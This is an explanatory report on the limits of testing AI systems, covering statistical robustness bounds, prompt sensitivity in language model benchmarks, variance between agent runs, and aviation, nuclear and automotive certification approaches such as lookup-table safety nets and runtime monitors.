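*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators use statistics of this kind to certify AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, that the system must withstand. The developer would then show that the system meets the target, using two existing tools that need no access to the weights.

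The first tool, RoMA, makes many randomly altered copies of one correctly classified image and records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong label's confidence crosses a set threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one category and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

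Using a bell curve to estimate the probability of extreme values assumes that the curve still fits beyond the range of the samples. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, while a thousand samples seldom reach beyond about three and a half. RoMA tests whether the values fit a bell curve, but only within the range the samples cover. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method will certify an unsafe system if sampling misses a narrow region of failures, and they describe such regions as common in highly non-linear models.

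Hoeffding's inequality does not require a bell curve, but at these levels it requires an extremely large number of samples. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use it to calculate in advance how many samples are needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, though they do not give the number. The formula is n = ln(1/α)/(2t²), where α is the risk of error and t the margin. With α = 0.01 and t = 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if RoMA gives every image a failure probability of 0. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6 × 10⁹ tests for the same confidence, about 500 million times fewer.

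The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much less demanding conditions. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test on text with typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points even though the values did not follow a bell curve. These are good results for estimating a failure rate of 5%, but an error of 1% is ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹.

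Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians, but report no measurements from it. The example also sets a target per hour, while RoMA calculates a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean about one failure in 10,000 hours if each image counted separately. gRoMA also averages only over images that the classifier labels correctly before they are disturbed, so the average leaves out any pedestrian the system misses in an undisturbed image.

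## What counts as an edge case when the input is text?

Boundary testing needs inputs with an order, and texts have no single order. No sentence comes just above "Please cancel my order" in the way that a value comes just above 17 in the age rule. Testers can order prompts by length and try an empty one and the longest that the language model accepts, but these two tests reveal little about the requests in between. The halving search fails too, because two sentences have no midpoint. A tester could turn one sentence into the other word by word, but most of the intermediate texts would be nonsense.

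Distance between texts is also hard to measure. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of characters one must change, add or delete to turn one text into another. "The payment is now due" and "The payment is not due" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) reworded questions without changing their answers. Edit distance, as a share of the text's length, averaged 0.48 for full paraphrases and 0.08 for changes to layout and capitalization.

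The response also varies at random, because a model usually samples from several likely tokens. Suppose a lender asks a language model to reply "approve" or "refuse", and it approves an application 60% of the time in one wording and 40% in another. The boundary between the two wordings is a change in the probability of approval, which a single run can't show. The tester needs about 100 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the tester needs about 2,450 runs of each.

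For text, an edge case is a wording whose response probabilities differ sharply from those of similar wordings, or one that is unusually likely to cause a failure.

### How many neighbours does a prompt have?

Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Replacing one token gives 1,000 × 99,999, or about 10⁸, different prompts. To replace two, the tester chooses a pair of positions and a new token for each, which gives

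(1,000 × 999 / 2) × 99,999² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵.

At 1,000 runs a second, with one run per prompt, testing the one-token changes would take 28 hours and testing the two-token changes about 160,000 years. These times don't include tests of added, deleted or reordered tokens.

Nearly all of these prompts contain a word that makes no sense in context, so a tester might ignore them. But there are also far too many sensible prompts to test. If just 50 words in a prompt each have one suitable synonym, the prompt has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, versions with roughly the same meaning.

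### Formatting, and how researchers score answers

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. The sensitivity to formatting persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so comparing two models in one format could be unfair to either.

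Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Log-likelihood scoring, a common method, compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and ignores what it would actually write. Other methods look for an answer in a fixed format and mark anything else as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

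The scoring method can change which of two models scores higher. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that on one set of cybersecurity questions, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models with five wordings of the same marking instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the verdicts under different wordings agreed at an average of 0.40. People given the same rewordings reached 0.80. The judges were more consistent when they checked answers against supplied evidence (0.69) than when they rated open-ended answers (0.28). Hua and colleagues' judges had an easier task, comparing each response with a known correct answer, and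 two different judge models gave nearly the same results as each other and as human markers. Hua and colleagues' finding therefore looks sound, but it does not justify the same trust in a judge that rates essays.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has little effect on modern models, which is true of average scores but less so of individual questions. Their human markers checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of these questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

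Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested this with 13 models and four benchmarks. They paraphrased each question several times, removed any paraphrases that failed automatic checks for whether the meaning had stayed the same, and had each model always choose its most likely next token. The table compares the answer to the original question with the most common answer across all its wordings.

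| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common answer | Questions where the two differ | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, school mathematics | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, common misconceptions | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

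In the last row, the accuracy is identical, but the result changed for nearly a quarter of the questions. The model got as many questions right only in the original wording as it did only by majority.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the conflicts. Human checkers judged the wordings equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases. If each of five paraphrases had a 5% chance of changing the question, 23% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. But Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but both groups still produced some conflicts.

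### Has the sensitivity shrunk?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models as well as open ones. They made several kinds of edit that left the correct answer unchanged, and recorded the largest fall in accuracy for each kind. The table shows the averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
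|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters around the prompt affected the commercial models much less than the small Llama model, but typos still lowered the commercial models' scores by 6 to 9 points. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each is the worst result in its group and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. They therefore could not separate the effect of an edit from random variation between runs.

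The results in *AgentDiff* seem to contradict the low figures for paraphrases. Zhang and Guo matched the edits by edit distance and found that paraphrases and synonyms changed a model's final answer about 20 percentage points more often than layout changes, reordered sentences and irrelevant additions did. The results differ partly because Zhang and Guo counted every changed answer, while *Brittlebench* measured the fall in average accuracy, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. The paraphrases also came from different models. GPT-4o wrote those for *Brittlebench* and may have made the questions clearer, whereas Zhang and Guo used a model with only 3 billion parameters, which is more likely to have changed a question's meaning without the automatic check detecting it.

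Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that the latest models handle paraphrased tasks only slightly better than earlier ones. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five paraphrases of each task, and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. Rewording caused more trouble than simulated tool failures. Because the ratio compares averages, it can stay near 1 while many individual results change.

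Formatting alone therefore no longer seems to cause differences of 76 points in leading models with sensible scoring, although no study has repeated the 2023 experiment on them under the same conditions. Individual answers are still unstable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It separates the effects of small groups of words from those of larger groups acting together, and finds that the effects of larger groups are the most sensitive to rewording. A tester who changes one word at a time would miss many of these effects, just as varying one input at a time missed the extremes of functions with interactions.

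### Checking answers against each other

Comparing responses across paraphrases is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any single input. The tester specifies a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the method to Chen and describes one relation for language models, in which replacing a word with its synonym should not change the sentiment of a text.

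Suppose a model sorts hotel reviews into positive, neutral and negative:

1. The tester gives it the review "The staff were friendly and the room was clean", and it answers "positive".
2. The tester replaces "friendly" with "welcoming" and runs the model again.
3. If the model now answers "neutral", at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the tester has found a failure without labelling either review.

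A relation can also limit the direction in which the output can change. For example, adding "The shower was broken" to a text should never make the label "positive" more likely. This is a kind of monotonicity, but checking one pair of texts doesn't prove that the relation holds for others.

Metamorphic testing cannot detect errors that preserve the expected relation between outputs. A model that answers "positive" to every review passes all the synonym tests. The relation may also fail to hold for a particular text. "Inexpensive" is a synonym of "cheap", but "The furniture looked cheap" is a complaint and "The furniture looked inexpensive" may not be. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore studies whether automatic checks of meaning make the tests more valid, though these checks can also be wrong.

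Random sampling causes false alarms. If a model labels a review "positive" 60% of the time and "neutral" 40%, two runs on exactly the same text will disagree 48% of the time, so the tester has to compare how often each label appears over many runs. The tester also has to think of useful relations. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a testing tool whose developers have collected 191 relations for language tasks and implemented 36 so far.

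### When a model takes many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file search. Everything it writes and every result a tool returns becomes part of the input to its next step, so a small difference early on can affect every later step. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of a mistake, only about 37% of runs would have no mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether agents recover from them.

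In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on 500 programming tasks, with two sets of supporting software and two levels of randomness. They ran each task ten times in each combination with the same prompt, for a total of 60,000 runs. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs of the same task had typically diverged by the fifth token at its usual level of randomness. With random sampling switched off, they still diverged, typically by token 56, because of effects such as rounding and how the server groups requests.

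Two runs of Qwen3-32B without random sampling were identical for 93 tokens. Then one began to write about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other about checking the source code in general. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. A small difference in wording can therefore precede opposite outcomes, but one pair of runs doesn't show how often it determines them.

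With one set of supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally difficult and every attempt independent, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. Instead, the agent solved some tasks all five times and failed others all five times, and for about 37% of tasks the result depended on the run. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, but leave testing this to future work.

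Zhang and Guo deliberately reworded questions and found that the agent's first action usually stayed the same, while its written reasoning drifted from the second step onwards. A tester who compared only the first actions would have missed the drift. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option that a web agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the similarity of the pages reached fell from 1 to 0.52. Two steps later the similarity had risen to 0.67, so the runs did not keep diverging.

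Some systems largely absorb a disturbance. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes 200-round conversations between several models, in which unrelated passages of text changed the course of the conversation only temporarily. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), disturbances hardly changed the length of a typical run. But for two kinds of disturbance, a few runs that looped nearly doubled the average ratio of text processed in disturbed runs to text processed in undisturbed ones. A tester who looked only at typical behaviour would miss these edge cases.

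### What can a score from one wording support?

A score from one wording is a fair estimate of average accuracy across similar wordings. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, the two were usually within 5 points and never more than 7.3 apart. One wording is therefore enough to separate a model that scores 90% from one that scores 60%, provided the scoring method suits both, but not to reliably rank models with similar scores. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. *AlienBench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.58 to 0.97 between the model rankings from six wordings of an open-ended task.

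One wording per question can be enough to estimate how often a model fails in use, if the tester samples both the questions and their wordings at random from real requests. If N such requests produce no failure, the 3/N limit on the failure rate applies. If the N inputs are instead benchmark questions in a standard format, the limit does not apply to requests from people who make typos or phrase things differently.

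To show that the model can reliably answer a particular question, testers need to try several wordings and, for an agent, repeat the runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when comparing agents with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Repeated runs measure performance only on the wordings tried. Forecasting performance on the worst wording also requires the assumptions about rare outputs that Jones and colleagues made.

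## How do certification rules deal with limits that testing cannot find?

Before an airline can fly with new safety-critical software, the developer has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe. Nobody can run the three billion failure-free hours of tests that the strictest target implies, so for ordinary software the authority relies heavily on evidence of how the developer specified, wrote and checked the program. Much of that evidence has no equivalent for a trained network. Aviation authorities have so far mainly kept networks out of the most critical functions, while engineers look for designs whose limits do not depend on what the network does.

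### What aviation asks of ordinary software

DO-178C is the standard for software on board aircraft. The aerospace industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a means of complying with their rules. The standard is not a law, so a developer can use another method, but has to persuade the authorities that it is as good.

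Under DO-178C, each piece of software has a level that depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Higher levels need more evidence, including more structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every statement and every outcome of every decision, plus MC/DC |
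| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

The tests come from the written requirements. Suppose a warning must sound whenever an aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground. Normal-range tests use valid heights, including values on both sides of 500. Robustness tests use inputs that should never occur, such as a height of −9,999 feet from a broken sensor. If some code has not run after these tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

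The robustness tests are still largely useful for a trained network, because ordinary code reads the sensors and rejects impossible values. Developers can still analyse the code that does the network's arithmetic and prove that it never crashes. The rest of the evidence is weaker. A requirement such as "find the runway in the camera image" contains no figure like 500 feet, so it gives the tester no boundary values. Nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Structural coverage loses the most value as evidence, because one test can bring it to 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, and neuron coverage is not a reliable substitute.

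### Advice to defence and nuclear testers

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include the large number of dimensions and the sensitivity of models to small changes in input. Both make it hard for a test team to generalise from the tests it has run.

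The guidebook separates average performance from worst-case behaviour. Traditional statistics often assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but machine-learning models can make extreme errors, especially on inputs far from the centre of their data. Suppose that in 10,000 tests, a model's estimate is off by 100 once and by 1 every other time. The average error is about 1.01, barely more than the 1 it would be without the extreme error. A tester who cares about limits also has to report the 100, which is only the worst error found so far.

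Developers can train a model to reduce its largest error, but this usually increases its average error. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to know which error the developer chose to minimise. Some contractors do not let the government run a model separately from the system around it. In that case, testers should design system tests to expose known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case behaviour. Before anyone reuses training data for a new mission, testers should also ask whether performance declines gradually or fails suddenly at the edge of the intended conditions, and whether they can map where this happens. Such a map would justify interpolation where performance changes smoothly, but with many inputs, making the map could take as many tests as interpolation would save. The department's guidebook recommends mathematical proof alongside physical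 tests, but it is advice to government test teams and does not set a pass mark.

The consultancy Adelard gave Britain's nuclear regulator a similar warning in its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). A model's output often varies so irregularly with its inputs that testers cannot interpolate between test results, so tests alone are very unlikely to provide the confidence that a nuclear site needs. Retraining the network to fix an error also undermines the earlier test evidence, because it changes the network's behaviour on all inputs and may cause new errors that seem unrelated to the repair.

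Adelard recommends making the safety argument about the whole system. A site operator could argue that the network's failures are harmless, for example because it only looks for trends in recorded data, or show that other equipment stops a failure from causing harm. In either case, nobody needs to know the network's worst response. The operator could also show that the network removes more risk than it adds, but this requires an estimate of how often the network fails and how badly. Adelard's report advises the regulator and does not create duties for operators.

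### The European route for aircraft

EASA has been writing guidance before approving its first applications. The main document is a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. In it, EASA asks for evidence that a model is stable and robust throughout its operating domain, including edge and corner cases (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it.

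The simplest generalisation bound shows why this is difficult. It treats training as picking one network from all those with the same number of weights. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. With so many to choose from, one may fit the training data well by luck. The developer would need about 1.4 billion training examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the rate in training.

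If the developer instead tests the finished network on new examples, about 15,000 are enough for the same margin, because the bound has to hold for only that one network. Sharper theoretical bounds exist, but EASA acknowledges that they are usually too loose for large networks. These figures all describe the average error rate, so even a tight bound would not rule out a large error on a narrow range of inputs that testing missed.

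EASA also commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to assess generalisation, data completeness and robustness. For robustness, EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists empirical, statistical and formal methods, which correspond to searching, sampling and proof. EASA has not chosen among them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, so each developer has to make a case for its own.

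EASA deals with the remaining uncertainty by limiting what a network may do. It will initially accept only components below levels A and B, and only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. In its first draft guidance, from 2021, EASA recognised that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, and that they might have to reduce the remaining risk in some other way.

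The concept paper is not itself binding, but until binding rules are ready, EASA can use it to set conditions for an individual application, which then apply to that developer. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

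In an overview for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". An authority can easily check whether a developer has tested some edge cases, but not whether it has tested all the important ones if nobody knows where the edge cases are.

### A shared standard, still in draft

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

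The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. If both authorities recognise it, as they already recognise DO-178C, developers will have one accepted way to certify less critical functions.

The FAA worries that the draft places too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on what the finished model does. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. Sensitivity is closely related to the Lipschitz constant, and measuring it at sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on that constant. This emphasis is reasonable, but developers would still have to infer how the model behaves between tested inputs.

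In the United States, the FAA works from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, which is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company's evidence covered the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results. The FAA agreed a method of compliance with the company but did not accept the network being only one component as a reason to relax the requirements. Work on more critical functions has begun. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) discusses a level A function, but it is a technical report and does not approve one.

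### Cars, loans and general rules

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for hazardous scenarios, remove or reduce the danger, and then argue that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough. The standard accepts evidence from analysis, simulation and road driving that the remaining risk is low, rather than requiring proof of a worst case.

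ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the guidance describes safety-related properties that a developer can use to build a safety argument. BSI has also published a worked example for a component that recognises traffic signs within a stated operating domain.

Simulation is an important part of the evidence. A trade article, All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, notes that nobody can drive through every possible snowstorm, and describes simulators that run millions of edge cases overnight. Those runs are still a sample. If the drives are random and none of them fails, the 3/N limit applies, but only to drives in that simulator. Whether it holds on real roads depends on how well the simulator reproduces them.

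ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 gives an overview of testing for AI in any industry and adapts established software-testing standards. A draft companion part on verification includes theorem proving and other formal methods for demonstrating robustness. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. They may use backup systems to make it robust. The article does not set a maximum failure rate or say how to show that a worst case is acceptable, so a developer could offer test results, statistics or a proof.

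The lender's model would have to comply, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the current date for high-risk duties on listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars come under the Act indirectly, through their own safety legislation, so EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

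### Making the input space smaller

A developer can make limits easier to establish by reducing the operating domain. The model with ten inputs and a steepness of at most 10 needed about 10¹⁷ tests to find its highest response to within 0.1. Halving the range of every input divides that number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Fixing five of the inputs leaves far fewer tests, 50⁵ or about 313 million, which take just over five minutes at a million tests a second.

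The system must then stay within the smaller domain. A program can easily check whether a distance is between 0 and 56,000 feet, but "good lighting" is much harder to define in terms of pixels. When inputs are hard to check, Adelard suggests changing the surroundings, for example by installing extra lights and monitoring the light level. At the extreme, an operator could allow only inputs that testers have already tried, but that would give up most of the benefit of a model that can respond to new ones.

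The outputs can have limits too. Ordinary code placed after a network can reduce every score above 100 to 100, and a mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. Either sets a definite maximum without testing the network. But as Adelard observes, a random number generator with the same stop would be equally safe. The developer still has to show that the network does its job well enough to be worth using.

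### Building a known shape into the network

A developer can also build monotonicity into the network. In a ReLU network whose weights are all zero or positive, no output can fall when an input rises. The lender can enter the loan amount with a minus sign, so that larger loans lower the score. As long as training never makes a weight negative, two tests at opposite corners of the input range find the exact lowest and highest scores.

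A ReLU network without negative weights is also convex, so its score can rise more and more steeply with income but can never level off. The developer can correct this by adding units that output the sum when it is negative and zero otherwise. These units also never decrease as their inputs rise, but they are concave, so they let the score level off. A monotone network is still unsuitable for a task in which the correct score rises with age until 50 and then falls.

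Alternatively, the developer can limit the network's steepness. Testers can measure a change in several inputs by the largest change in any one of them, as they did for the grid. A ReLU unit's output then changes by at most that amount times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If the developer keeps this sum at or below 1 for every unit, no layer can enlarge a change, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, the grid then needs 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) tests, which take about ten seconds at a million a second.

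However, a response that goes from 0 to 1 must then spread the change over the full range of at least one input. Such a network cannot copy a rule that switches abruptly, and it could not contain the hidden peak, whose steepness is 20. If the task requires a sharp change, the developer has to allow a larger constant and run more tests.

### A network with a list of its mistakes

Another design lets the network make mistakes but stores the right answer for each one. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied this design, which they call a safety net. They used two simplified, openly available collision-avoidance systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. One, HCAS, advises pilots to turn, and the other, VCAS, advises them to climb or descend.

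Both systems come with a lookup table that gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of inputs. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables and then proceeded as follows:

1. Run the network on every grid point.
2. Wherever its advice differs from the lookup table, store the input and the correct advice in a list of exceptions.
3. In flight, round the measured inputs to the nearest grid point.
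4. If that point is on the list, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

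The complete system always agrees with the lookup table at the grid points, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. The two systems together have about 38.6 million grid points, and going through all of them would take about half an hour at the speeds the researchers measured on an ordinary processor.

Step 3 removes the problem of interpolation. The network never receives an input between grid points, so a hidden peak there could not affect the advice. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the generalisation bound, because no input to the network is new. This is their interpretation, not a decision by the agency.

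Rounding makes the inputs less accurate. HCAS uses 41 values for the angle to the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the rounded angle can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At 50,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's apparent position by nearly 4,000 feet. The original systems blend the values at neighbouring grid points, so their advice may differ from the safety net's. An earlier version of the design used a verifier to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each small box of inputs. This covers inputs between the grid points, but it takes much more computation, and the researchers applied it only to fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

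The case for saving memory is weaker than the case for safety. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. Since the safety net returns only the advice at each grid point, a plain array with one byte per point would give the same answers. It would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. The researchers expect a more compact format could shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. They say their sizes are not estimates for a certified system, whose grid would be far larger. It remains to be shown whether the network saves memory at that scale.

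The design also needs a complete test oracle and few enough inputs to test every combination. Collision avoidance meets both requirements because the lookup table is the specification, but camera-based pedestrian detection meets neither.

### Who checks the monitor?

Most systems have no lookup table to fall back on, but their developers can add a monitor, a separate component that checks the network and switches control to a simpler system when it detects a problem. The monitor can also fail, so someone has to test it too.

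The objection is very strong if testers rely on statistics. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours, and the whole system is allowed to fail only once in 10⁹ hours. The monitor can then miss at most one mistake in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, it must catch about 30,000 mistakes without missing any to show this with 95% confidence. At one mistake per 100,000 hours, collecting them takes about three billion hours, as long as it would take to test the whole system without any knowledge of its parts. Testers could provoke mistakes instead, but these may differ from the ones that occur in use.

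The objection is much weaker if the monitor follows a short written rule. A check that rejects distances outside 0 to 56,000 feet is an ordinary program, so boundary testing works on it and DO-178C applies in full. That check would not catch the hidden peak, which lies well inside the allowed ranges, but an equally simple check on outputs can. If a response above 0.8 is dangerous, a few lines of code can block it, and tests on either side of 0.8 will show whether they work. The peak then can't do any harm, even if nobody finds it.

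Short rules can detect only some failures. If a pedestrian detector wrongly reports an empty road, its output is still valid, so a threshold check cannot catch the error. Adelard notes that if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, developers would use that program instead of the network.

For harder cases, some researchers train monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Others treat low confidence from the network itself as a warning. A trained monitor also has a decision boundary that nobody specified, so edge-case inputs for testing it are hard to choose too. Adelard warns against treating a confidence value as a probability and advises operators not to rely heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs.

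Even a perfect monitor needs a safe fallback. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Adelard expects that in most cases no conventional program can take over the network's task, which leaves a human operator, who has to understand the situation and act in time. False alarms are also a problem, because a monitor that checks once a second and raises one in every 100,000 checks will interrupt the system about every 28 hours.
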